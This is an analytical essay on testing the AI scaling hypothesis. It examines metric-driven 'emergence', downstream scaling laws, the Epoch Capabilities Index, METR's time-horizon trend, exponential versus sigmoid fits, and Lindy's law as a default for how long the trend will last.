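The scaling hypothesis can be tested even if no one can predict which abilities a larger model will gain. Physicists can't predict when a particular radioactive atom will decay, but they can predict very accurately how many atoms in a sample will decay in an hour. Similarly, a proponent who doesn't know which abilities will come next could list 100 tasks that current models fail and make the testable prediction that a model trained with ten times the compute will pass at least 30.

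No result can refute an open-ended claim such as "larger models will develop new abilities", because if the next model has none, supporters of the claim can wait for the one after. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's conclusion is correct for claims of this kind, which are common. It also applies to a sceptic who predicts that scaling will stop improving models but gives no measure and no date.

An unfalsifiable claim may still be true. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin point out that things were hot and cold long before anyone invented a thermometer, but they complain that AI researchers have no comparable instrument for measuring intelligence. Psychologists trust intelligence tests for humans partly because people who do well on one kind of reasoning task tend to do well on others, which suggests a common underlying ability. Commentators have given language models IQ scores too, but Rushing and Gomez-Lavin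 report that the models' results lacked the expected correlations, which makes the scores close to meaningless.

This is a serious problem for forecasts about "reasoning" or "intelligence" in general, but it matters much less for forecasts about a specified task. If someone predicts that a model will prove a particular theorem, and a computer then checks the proof, we can tell whether the prediction came true without a theory of machine psychology.

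### How a metric can create a jump

The paper by Schaeffer and colleagues is now mainly of historical interest, but its point about measurement still applies. They argued that many apparent jumps came from metrics that distort a steady improvement in the error rate per token. According to Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, the sudden gains in arithmetic across OpenAI's GPT models disappeared when Schaeffer's team counted how many tokens needed changing instead of scoring answers as right or wrong. The team also made vision models appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a suitable metric.

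For a 20-token answer, LeCun's formula for compounding errors gives the chance of an exact match, meaning every token is right, as the accuracy per token raised to the power of 20.

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact-match success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 6 | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

At a per-token accuracy of 0.70, a model would usually get no successes on a 200-question test, and an observer might conclude that it lacked the ability. As accuracy rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the success rate rises from 12% to 82%. The number of wrong tokens doesn't change as abruptly, though this gain in accuracy is larger than it looks because it requires a tenfold drop in the error rate.

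A modest-looking gain in accuracy per token can thus turn a nearly useless model into a fairly reliable one. Such a jump is a "mirage" only in the sense that accuracy per token doesn't change suddenly. The jump is real for anyone who needs the complete answer, since a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. The calculation also offers a way to make the strong hypothesis testable. A forecaster who can extrapolate accuracy per token can publish a prediction, while exact-match success is still close to zero, that it will pass 50% when accuracy per token reaches about 0.966. This depends on errors being roughly independent, which the forecaster would have to check.

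A better metric doesn't remove every jump. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites later work in which some breakthroughs remained "stubbornly emergent".

### Predicting a particular task from loss

Lourie and colleagues examined a more exact version of the strong hypothesis, based on downstream scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's performance on a task from its loss. In the best case, plotting performance against a simple transformation of the loss, such as its exponential, gives a straight line. Researchers can then fit the line to small models and extend it to large ones.

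"Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks" re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably with scale. On the other 28, performance got worse, changed direction, improved very noisily, showed no trend, or jumped suddenly. Researchers commonly use these tasks, so the irregular cases weren't obscure.

The outcome also depended on choices that seem harmless, such as which text researchers use to measure loss. To compare models trained on different collections of text, they have to measure each model's loss on the same text. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two large collections, C4 and RedPajama. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, RedPajama looked better when they measured loss on C4. With the same models and test scores, C4 looked better when they measured loss on a collection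 of computer code.

Scaling trends also varied between laboratories. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a 2025 study by Magnusson and colleagues, where three of them showed a different trend. On CommonsenseQA, one study found a clean scaling law, while the other found that performance changed direction as loss fell. The two studies had offered the models different numbers of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the studies disagreed because the models in one of them covered too narrow a range of losses for a trend to show.

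These findings undermine any forecast that assumes a smooth relation between loss and performance on an untested task. Scaling could still help on more than 39% of tasks, because a breakthrough counts as irregular even though the larger models did better. The models in the 2025 study had only 20 million to 1 billion parameters, and small models often score close to chance on difficult tasks, which can hide a trend. Lourie and colleagues say their result applies to current practice and think better techniques may make these laws more reliable.

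### Merging benchmarks into one scale

Proponents can avoid the irregularity of single tasks by forecasting a combined score across many tasks. This also answers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, because it replaces the claim that "new abilities will emerge" with a numerical forecast that can turn out wrong. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) present the best-known method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They wanted a scale that would stay useful as models improve, since new models quickly reach the top of old benchmarks and old models score near zero on new ones.

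The method gives each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumes that

score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Take an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3. GPT-4, which has an estimated capability of 1.60, should score about 23% on it, and GPT-5, at 2.65, about 88%.

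A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared through other models tested on both. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1.

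This procedure used no release dates or compute figures, yet the estimated capability of the best models rose in a nearly straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). The gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 is about the same size. Extending the line to October 2028 gives a capability of about 4.4, which converts to a time horizon of 17 weeks (interval 2.6 to 30 weeks). The time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time.

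The research group Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. On this scale, 0.55 units is about 13 points. Starting from GPT-5's release in August 2025, the forecast implies a score of about 161 on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released that day, scored 162.5. This is a good result for the method, though ten months is a short test.

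An earlier forecast would have been less accurate. When Ho and colleagues fitted their line only to models released before September 2024, it slightly underestimated the following year's scores. They chose that cutoff as the hardest test because OpenAI was about to release the first reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. Epoch AI calculated in September 2026 that the best scores had risen by 14 points a year since the cutoff, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Extending the slower trend to June 2026 gives about 144, nearly 19 points too low, which shows that a numerical forecast can fail because progress is faster than expected.

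It isn't clear how general this acceleration is. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data on each of four measures and compared how well they predicted the later data. Three of the measures had accelerated, including the index. The exception was WeirdML, a test in which models have five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI cautions that the three accelerating measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and developers can easily apply reinforcement learning.

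### What a merged scale can test

The index can rise for reasons other than increased compute. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms would have added about 0.3 units a year even if developers had kept training compute constant. That is more than half of the total yearly rise, although their plausible range runs from 0.1 to 0.5. A forecast of the index therefore tests whether AI will keep improving, not whether scaling up existing methods is enough.

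Another of their results comes closer to the strong scaling hypothesis. They looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models. The models within each generation shared the same algorithms and data but differed in compute. Capability rose on average by 0.168 units for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute, or about 0.39 units for every tenfold increase in compute. Anyone with the money could test this claim, and possibly refute it, by training a larger model with the same recipe. The estimate is shaky because it rests on only four models in each generation, and the tenfold figures for the separate generations range from about 0.28 to 0.46.

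It is also unclear what the single capability score measures. On benchmarks with more than 40 known scores, the method's predictions accounted for about 81% of the variation in the actual scores. This weakens Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's objection that machines' scores on different tests aren't related, but it doesn't show that the tests measure anything like human intelligence. The scores may be related simply because newer models are better at most things. Claude models also did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, so two models with the same capability score may be good at different things.

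Developers might also train specifically for the benchmarks they advertise. Ho and colleagues checked this by comparing benchmarks on which leading developers had reported results with benchmarks on which they hadn't. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, a difference that is equivalent to less than three months of progress and could be due to chance.

A model that does well on benchmarks of either kind may still not do well at a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two models at the top of Epoch's index. A forecast of the index can therefore be correct without showing when models will do such work well.

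Finally, Epoch AI recalculates every score on the index as it adds models and benchmarks, so earlier scores can shift by a few points, according to the website Globaia, which charts the index. In June 2026 the news site ProPakistani reported scores of 161 for Claude Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. By September, Epoch AI's figures were 162.5 and 161.7. Shifts of this size equal a month or two of progress at the current rate. This matters for forecasts. For example, Epoch AI's trend line implies a score of 169.9 for a record-setting model released on 31 December 2026, with a 90% interval from 166.2 to 176.3. Anyone checking a result near the edge of that interval will need to know which version of the index to use.

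### The public record behind the forecasts

Testing whether compute increases ability requires measurements of both for the same models. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, searched the public record up to 12 August 2026 for such measurements. Costa had set out to forecast AI milestones but found that the data were inadequate for the planned analysis.

The audit covers 62 AI systems, 35 with published weights and 27 closed. Costa found compute estimates for all 35 open systems but only 8 of the closed ones, and for none of the closed systems from 2026. Time horizon measurements were available for 26 of the closed systems and none of the open ones, so only seven systems had both. Those seven were not a representative sample, and a line fitted to them would not isolate the effect of compute, because newer systems generally have better algorithms and data as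 well as more compute. The gaps in the data are also not random, because companies choose what to disclose.

Revising a benchmark can also change the measured rate of progress. METR replaced the first version of its time-horizon test with version 1.1, and seven systems have results on both. Costa found that a doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponded to an increase by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one (a slope of 1.206 on a logarithmic scale, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390). If that relation held generally, a trend that doubled every six months on the old test would double about every five months on the new one, with no change in the models. Someone who combined old and new results without adjusting them could mistake part of this difference for faster progress.

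It is not obvious how to adjust the scores, because the result depends on the scale used. Costa took six systems with scores on both MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, and estimated how much MMLU-Pro scores change for each unit change in MMLU scores. The slope was 0.98 on a logit scale, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, but 1.31 for raw percentages and 1.98 for their logarithms. Ho and colleagues face a similar choice. They use an S-shaped function, but a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted their data about equally well. With six systems, Costa could reliably detect only slope changes of about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% change would take roughly 23 to 31 systems.

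Many of the measurements are also not independent of one another. METR's time-horizon programme produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit (73%). The record lists 16 sources, but Costa calculates that it is as concentrated as if it came from 1.85 sources of equal size. The 52 METR results share tasks and scoring methods, so an error in either could affect all of them in the same direction. A forecaster who treated them as 52 separate confirmations would be far too confident.

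These percentages describe a sample that one researcher selected, and a different sample would give different percentages. They also don't apply directly to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on many more benchmarks. Costa covers only public evidence. Developers know how much compute they used and can run any test on their own models, so they may be able to test claims about scaling that outsiders can't.

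Costa doesn't conclude that forecasting is impossible, and accepts that a trend over time can be useful even when nobody knows the compute. The audit instead asks forecasters to publish six things:

- exactly what they are predicting, and for which systems
- the version of the benchmark, and how it relates to earlier versions
- the model's set-up, including its tools and how much compute it may use to answer
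- the systems for which they have both the predictor and the outcome, and how they handle missing data
- where the measurements came from, and which of them are independent
- a fixed plan for checking the forecast against later results

Epoch AI's trend line meets part of this standard, since it comes with the data, the method and an interval for each date. A forecast that attributes the gains to scaling would also need compute figures, and only the developers have those for the newest closed models.

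## Choosing between an exponential and an S-curve

The best-known trend line in AI forecasting, from METR, plots the length of software task that the best models can complete against their release dates, without using compute figures. From 2019 to 2025 the points lay close to an exponential curve, and many forecasts, including AI 2027, have built on it. In February 2026 three researchers argued that an S-curve, or sigmoid, fitted the points better. A sigmoid starts out like an exponential and then levels off, so the two curves hardly differ over the past but give very different predictions for the next few years.

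### How METR measures a time horizon

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues assembled 170 tasks that take skilled people from one second to 30 hours. A three-second task is to pick out the shell script from four file names. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data between two formats, working out the conversion rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast.

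METR hired professionals to attempt most of the tasks against the clock, and took the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For 21 tasks it had to rely on researchers' estimates. Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted the curve

P(success) = σ(β · (ln h − ln t))

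where t is the length of the task. This has the same form as the equation that Ho and colleagues fitted, with ln h in place of capability and ln t in place of difficulty, except that the slope β belongs to the model and not to the benchmark. Success is 50% likely when t equals h, so h is the model's time horizon. With h at 100 minutes and β at 0.86, the curve gives a success rate of 80% on 20-minute tasks and 20% on 500-minute tasks. That is a typical slope, since Kwa and colleagues found that the length models manage 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than the length they manage half the time.

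This curve is also S-shaped, but it describes how one model does on tasks of different lengths. The dispute is over how h grows as developers release new models.

METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that a two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Agents usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success varies widely from one task to another. When GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, it always solved about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, never solved another third, and solved the rest some of the time.

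### The seven-month doubling

Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, which means they modeled the horizon's growth as exponential. The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025. In the fitted trend, the horizon doubles every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240 days.

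METR reported an R² of 0.98 for the trend, meaning that the line accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. But the horizon grew by a factor of about 3,300 between GPT-2 and o3, and many steadily rising curves would get a high R² over such a range. A high R² is also not evidence about what happens after the last point. Better evidence for the trend is that the 2023 to 2025 trend, fitted without the shortest tasks, agreed with the trend since 2019.

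The doubling time is more certain than any single horizon. If METR's tasks are easy for AI given their length, every model's horizon is too long by a similar factor and the doubling time hardly changes. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by varying the human times within their uncertainty. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR gave harder tasks to stronger professionals, which might also change the doubling time. *WeirdML Time Horizons* used a different benchmark and a language model's estimates of how long people would need, and found that horizons doubled about every five months between June 2023 and February 2026.

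Kwa and colleagues also extended the trend line, which reaches a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. In the first version of their paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, this range began in late 2028. They warned that the range leaves out their two largest sources of doubt, which are whether the trend will change and whether the tasks resemble real work.

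### The case for a sigmoid

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took METR's horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. To these they fitted a sigmoid,

h(d) = γ · σ(δ₁ · d + δ₂)

where d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. Such a curve grows fastest at its inflection point, where it has reached half its ceiling, and slows from then on. Kwa and colleagues had considered a sigmoid and set it aside because its inflection point lay far in the future. Ge and colleagues found it in the past, on 6 June 2025. The mean squared error was 27 for their sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential, which corresponds to typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes.

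They also had a reason to expect a slowdown. They thought the gains from bigger models and more data were running out when OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and that reasoning then kept the overall trend going. New technologies tend to improve fastest just after they appear, so this boost should fade as well.

The horizons METR had published by late 2025 gave some reason to suspect a bend in the curve. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the original estimates as 94 minutes for o3 and 173 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which was released seven months later. That is a doubling about every eight months, much slower than the doubling every 109 days that METR had estimated for models since 2024.

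Ge and colleagues called continued exponential growth plausible. They said their aim was "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth", not to produce a rigorous forecast.

### Why the sigmoid fitted better

Ge and colleagues measured the fit in-sample, on the same 15 models they had used to choose the curve. This favours the sigmoid, which has three adjustable parameters where the exponential has two. The part of the sigmoid that covers the data also approaches an exponential as its ceiling rises. So if both curves are chosen to minimise the same error, the best sigmoid will always fit at least as well as the best exponential, even when the true trend is exponential.

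The two curves minimise different errors, however. METR's line minimises squared error in the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues fitted their sigmoid to raw horizons and then compared both curves on raw horizons. If a curve is 20% off for a model with a two-minute horizon and 20% off for another with a 160-minute horizon, the two misses count equally on a log scale. On raw horizons, the misses are 0.4 and 32 minutes, so the second counts 6,400 times as much once squared.

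In practice, the last few models therefore decide the result. METR originally estimated horizons of 5.4, 8.5 and 9.2 minutes for GPT-4, a later version of it and GPT-4o. Predicting zero for all three would add only 12 to the mean squared error over 15 models, while a 20% miss on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would add 80. Although a forecaster who cares about minutes could defend this weighting, raw error gives the most weight to the longest horizons, which are the least certain in minutes because the errors in METR's estimates are roughly proportional to the horizon. Ge and colleagues list both problems among their limitations and accept that the comparison isn't fair.

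Even a fair comparison couldn't have ruled out either curve. If an exponential and a sigmoid start out together, and the sigmoid's ceiling is ten times the exponential's current value, the sigmoid is now only 9% below the exponential. According to a March analysis by METR (2026), the choice of tasks alone often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in both directions, which would hide a 9% gap. METR explains on its results page that it doesn't fit a sigmoid because small changes in the data produce "wildly different" ceilings. That is a good reason to distrust any fitted ceiling, including one from mid-2025, but not a reason to think there is no ceiling.

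### What a theorem about multiplied sigmoids proves

Ge and colleagues went on to model how progress that is going to level off could have looked exponential for so long. They treated a model's horizon as its base ability multiplied by a boost from reasoning:

h(d) = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

Both b and r are sigmoids, and r counts only for models that developers have trained to reason. When one component stalls, rapid growth in the other can keep the product rising. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The model's projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

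The large error that Ge and colleagues found with exponentials is weak evidence about which kind of growth is right. Their model had a mean squared error of 204 with sigmoids for both components and 2,875 with exponentials, which they took as support for sigmoids. But METR's curve, a single exponential with an error of 340, is the special case of their exponential version in which γ₂ is zero. If they had minimised raw error, the exponential version would have had an error of at most 340. They instead maximised the likelihood of the underlying successes and failures, so the 2,875 reflects how they fitted the model.

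Their Theorem 3.1 is about a simpler product of k sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα), with α at least 2

- Before time 0, every factor is growing exponentially, so f grows roughly like e^(kx).
- Between the first inflection point and the last, the factors that have already turned stay close to 1 and the rest keep growing. With three factors, the growth rate falls from about 3 to 2 and then to 1.
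- After the last inflection point, f always lies between 1/4 and 1.

One line of the published proof is wrong. For α = 2, it requires σ(2), which is about 0.88, to be at least 0.93. The bound that line was meant to establish is still true, because the product never falls below about 0.43, so the theorem holds.

The theorem can't show that AI progress will level off, because it assumes a fixed number of components. If capability is a product of k sigmoids, it must flatten once the last one levels off. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their model predicts a plateau "unless significant breakthroughs happen", and they leave others to judge whether any will. Suppose instead that a new component arrives every two years and eventually multiplies the horizon by ten. Each component levels off, yet the horizon doubles about every seven months on average, which is METR's original trend. The disagreement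 is about whether new components will keep arriving, and neither the theorem nor the curve fit is evidence about that.

The theorem also can't account for the stretch of growth that started the argument, in which METR's doubling times have become shorter since 2024. The logarithm of a sigmoid always curves downwards, and so does a sum of such logarithms, so the growth rate of f can only fall and its doubling time can only get longer. Growth can speed up in the model that Ge and colleagues fitted, because its reasoning term starts at 1 and then climbs, but the theorem doesn't cover a term of that form.

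### What the next models scored

An out-of-sample test compares a curve with data not used to fit it. Ge and colleagues don't state their sigmoid's ceiling, but we can estimate it. The curve reaches half its ceiling on 6 June 2025. The models released just before and after that date, o3 and Grok 4, had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes, so the ceiling should be roughly 200 minutes.

On 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper, METR had already published a result for Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 289 minutes. The sigmoid's prediction is too low by at least about 89 minutes, which makes its squared error nearly 300 times the in-sample average of 27. This result wasn't decisive by itself, because the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes.

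In late January METR also changed its set of tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* has 228 tasks, including 31 that are at least eight hours long, up from 14. Most estimates for recent models rose, GPT-5's by 55%, while those for older models fell. From o3 to GPT-5, the horizon grew at a rate of one doubling every 204 days on the old tasks and every 137 days on the new ones. At least part of the bend that Ge and colleagues saw therefore came from the old set of tasks.

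On 20 February, eleven days after the paper's date, METR added Claude Opus 4.6. Its horizon was about 12 hours, 3.6 times the sigmoid's ceiling. Cotra gives the interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Raising the ceiling by 55% to allow for the new tasks brings it to about 5.2 hours, still just below that interval.

In a March analysis, METR looked for reasons the 12-hour figure might be too high. Other reasonable ways of fitting the success curve lowered it by up to 35%. Leaving out the tasks METR has made public lowered it to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR also couldn't rule out that correcting errors in the task lengths would lower it by up to 60%, which would leave 4.8 hours. All of these results are above 200 minutes, although several corrections combined could bring the figure below that.

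The seven-month exponential didn't do very well either. Starting from Opus 4.5's revised 320 minutes, it predicts about 6.8 hours for a model released two and a half months later, a little over half of what METR measured. This is within the interval, so Opus 4.6 alone doesn't refute the old rate. But on the new tasks, METR put the doubling time at 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024, so the original trend correctly predicted growth but underestimated its speed.

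Ge and colleagues wrote in February that it was critical to check, as new data came in, which models had forecast progress more accurately. Their simple sigmoid failed that test within two weeks. Yet the version for ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference, has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. In its abstract they repeat that the inflection point "has already passed" and that they aren't offering a rigorous forecast, and they don't mention the newer scores. They rightly add a call for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts, but the title is too strong for a fit to 15 old points to support.

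### Longer tasks and METR's own caveats

By May 2026 the models were becoming too capable for the test to measure reliably. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated how long the others would take. Near the top of such a suite, chance results on a few tasks can make progress appear to jump or level off.

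METR therefore built harder tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models reached up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. The 3.6-month figure is a better guide than the eight-month doubling time implied by comparing those 27 hours with Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February, because the two measurements used different tasks. Cotra's January forecast for the end of the year had a median of 24 hours, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. It seemed too low by March but looks about right on the harder tasks, so the apparent accuracy of such a forecast depends heavily on which tasks are used to measure horizons.

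The November figures are also evidence against the two-component model, which put the inflection point of the reasoning boost in June. As Newsroom America reported, some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Ge and colleagues could reply that a new component has appeared, perhaps AI's own contribution to research. They would then need to say in advance what counts as a component, because a model that gains one whenever it would otherwise fail can't be tested.

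METR's times come from people who are new to the problem, such as freelancers, so the 27-hour figure doesn't mean that AI can do 27 hours of any professional's work. Employees who know a project are much faster. On a small set of METR's own programming issues, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and that the models did about as well as the contractors' times would suggest. If the same ratio held for the new tasks, 27 hours of work for a contractor would take an experienced maintainer 1.5 to 5.4 hours. Models also do worse on tasks that are messier or call for judgement, and METR's tasks are cleaner than most paid work. Within the original suite, though, performance improved at a similar rate on the messier tasks and the rest.

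Exponential growth in time horizon may not mean exponential growth in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length. They found that difficulty for AI hardly changes for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If ability rose steadily, the horizon would grow quickly through the easy range and more slowly after it. The best models crossed that range between GPT-4 and early 2025, which may explain some of the apparent speed-up in 2024 but can't explain the later growth, because models had reached the harder range by then.

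Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge the exponential growth of the horizon itself. But on the scale built by Ho and colleagues, the capability of the best models rose in a nearly straight line over much of the same period, so the exponential shape depends as much on METR's unit of measurement as on AI.

### What the failure of one curve refutes

The scores since December 2025 support the claim that, up to November 2026, horizons on METR's kind of task kept growing at least as fast as the original trend. They refute the sigmoid with an inflection point in June 2025 and a ceiling of about 200 minutes, but not sigmoids in general. A sigmoid with a ceiling of 10,000 hours would fit every horizon METR has measured about as well as an exponential does, and physical limits make some ceiling likely. The scores also don't confirm the seven-month exponential, whose predictions missed too.

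A sceptic who still expects a sigmoid could improve on the failed forecast by naming a ceiling and a date by which the doubling time, measured on a fixed set of tasks, will have lengthened by a stated amount. A proponent of the exponential could predict that it will not have lengthened that much. On a sigmoid, the growth rate is its initial value multiplied by (1 − h/γ), where h is the horizon and γ is the ceiling. If horizons start out doubling every 3.6 months, the doubling time is 4 months when the horizon reaches a tenth of the ceiling and 7.2 months when it reaches half. A lengthening from 3.6 to 4 months would be too small to detect with data as noisy as METR's, so there might be little sign of a ceiling until the horizon was a substantial fraction of the way there.

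## Default expectations and the burden of proof

Benchmark scores may give little sign of a ceiling until models are close to it, so forecasters need some other basis for guessing how long growth will last. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander proposes a default for people who don't fully understand what drives a trend. The argument, published in May, runs as follows:

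1. Every exponential eventually levels off, because growth meets physical or practical limits.
2. This doesn't tell us when, and forecasters have often called the turn too early.
3. The best guide to the timing is a model of the process behind the trend.
4. Someone without such a model should expect a trend to last about as long as it already has.
5. AI has been improving quickly for about seven years, so the default is about seven more.
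6. Anyone who claims that AI will never reach some worrying level should therefore either present a model or explain why they reject the default.

### Calling the turn too early, and too late

Alexander's first example is the United Nations' projections for countries with falling birth rates. The UN kept predicting that the decline would slow, but birth rates kept falling at much the same pace. His second is solar power, where the International Energy Agency (IEA) predicted year after year that new capacity would level off, but it kept growing. His third is the sigmoid fitted to METR's time horizons, which the next models exceeded.

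The solar example looks less clear now. Alexander wrote that solar deployment grows at the same rate every year, but growth in annual additions slowed from 85% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025, according to pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026). The IEA now expects additions to fall from 634 gigawatts in 2025 to 547 in 2026, the first drop in more than a decade, as Øvrebø (2026) reports in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*. The main cause is China, where a 2025 reform forced solar producers to sell their power on the open market at much lower prices. In August the analysis firm BloombergNEF still forecast 649 gigawatts, which it has since cut to 556. After years in which forecasters predicted a downturn too early, at least one of them predicted it too late. The downturn may be brief, since both organisations expect additions to grow again from 2027.

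Alexander picked these three forecasts because they failed, so we can't use them to estimate how often such forecasts fail. A fair count would need a list of trends drawn up before anyone knew how they would turn out. The list would probably include some that did bend, like the growth rate of the world's population, which peaked in the 1960s and has since more than halved. The examples do support the second step of the argument, that knowing a trend must end some day is not a reason to expect it to end now.

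### Lindy's law

Alexander's default is called Lindy's law, a name that the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot took from an anecdote about the careers of comedians. If something has lasted for a time t, the probability that it will last at least a further time s is

P = t / (t + s)

Alexander illustrates the idea with geysers. If all we know about a geyser is that it last erupted ten minutes ago, the formula gives a 60/70 chance, or 86%, that it will erupt within the next hour. If it last erupted 100,000 years ago, the chance is about one in 900 million.

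For AI, Alexander counts from 2019, which many people treat as the start of the scaling era. A seven-year trend has a 7/9 chance of lasting two more years, so the chance that it ends sooner is 2/9, or 22%.

Alexander writes that a process will "on average" continue for as long as it already has. In *The Lindy Effect*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2023) shows that whether this is true depends on the kind of average. Under the formula above, the median remaining time equals the present age, but the mean is infinite because a few things last enormously long. For the mean to equal the age, the survival probability has to be the square of what that formula gives. The chance that the AI trend ends within two years is then 1 − (7/9)², or 40%, and the median remaining time drops from 7 years to 2.9.

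The start date matters even more. The table uses the original formula and counts from May 2026.

| Start of the trend | Age | Chance of ending within two years | Even odds of lasting until |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, when deep learning took off in image recognition | 14 years | 13% | 2040 |
| 2019, the usual start of the scaling era | 7 years | 22% | 2033 |
| September 2024, the first reasoning model | 20 months | 55% | January 2028 |

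Alexander calls the 2019 date somewhat arbitrary. The latest date has a good case, because Alexander also writes that a trend's age should be measured from the last time it changed shape. Epoch AI's index sped up at about the time of the first reasoning models, and METR's doubling time has been shorter since 2024. Measured from the latest date, another change of shape within two years was slightly more likely than not. But Lindy's law doesn't predict whether a trend will speed up or slow down, and the last change was a speed-up.

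The law doesn't supply a growth rate either. Suppose METR's time horizon starts at 27 hours and the trend lasts two more years. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach about 2,700 hours, or 16 working months. If it doubles every seven months, as in METR's original trend, it will reach about 290 hours, or less than two working months.

### What the formula assumes

Ord describes several ways to derive the formula, one of which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Someone draws balls from an urn of black and white balls, putting each one back, and at the start considers every possible share of black balls equally likely. After n white balls in a row, the chance that the next is black is 1/(n + 2). The contents of the urn never change, but a long run of white is evidence that it holds few black balls, so a longer run is a reason to expect more white draws before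 a black one. Likewise, the longer a trend has lasted, the longer it can be reasonable to expect it to continue, even if nothing about it has become more robust.

The astrophysicist Richard Gott estimated how long things will last by assuming that we observe them at a random moment in their lives. There is then a 50% chance that a thing will last at least as long again as it already has. In 1969, Gott used this reasoning to predict that the Berlin Wall would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later. He also applied the rule to the 44 Broadway plays running on one day in 1993. By 2016, 42 of them had closed, all within the predicted 95% range. But that range runs from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times it, so for a seven-year AI trend it would stretch from about nine weeks to 273 years.

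The physicist Carlton Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, objects that Gott's reasoning applies only to something whose age we don't yet know. Once we know the age, our prediction should depend on how long things of that kind tend to last. The formula still holds if, before learning the age, we assumed that the probability density of the total duration T fell as 1/T², which means that no length of time stands out as typical.

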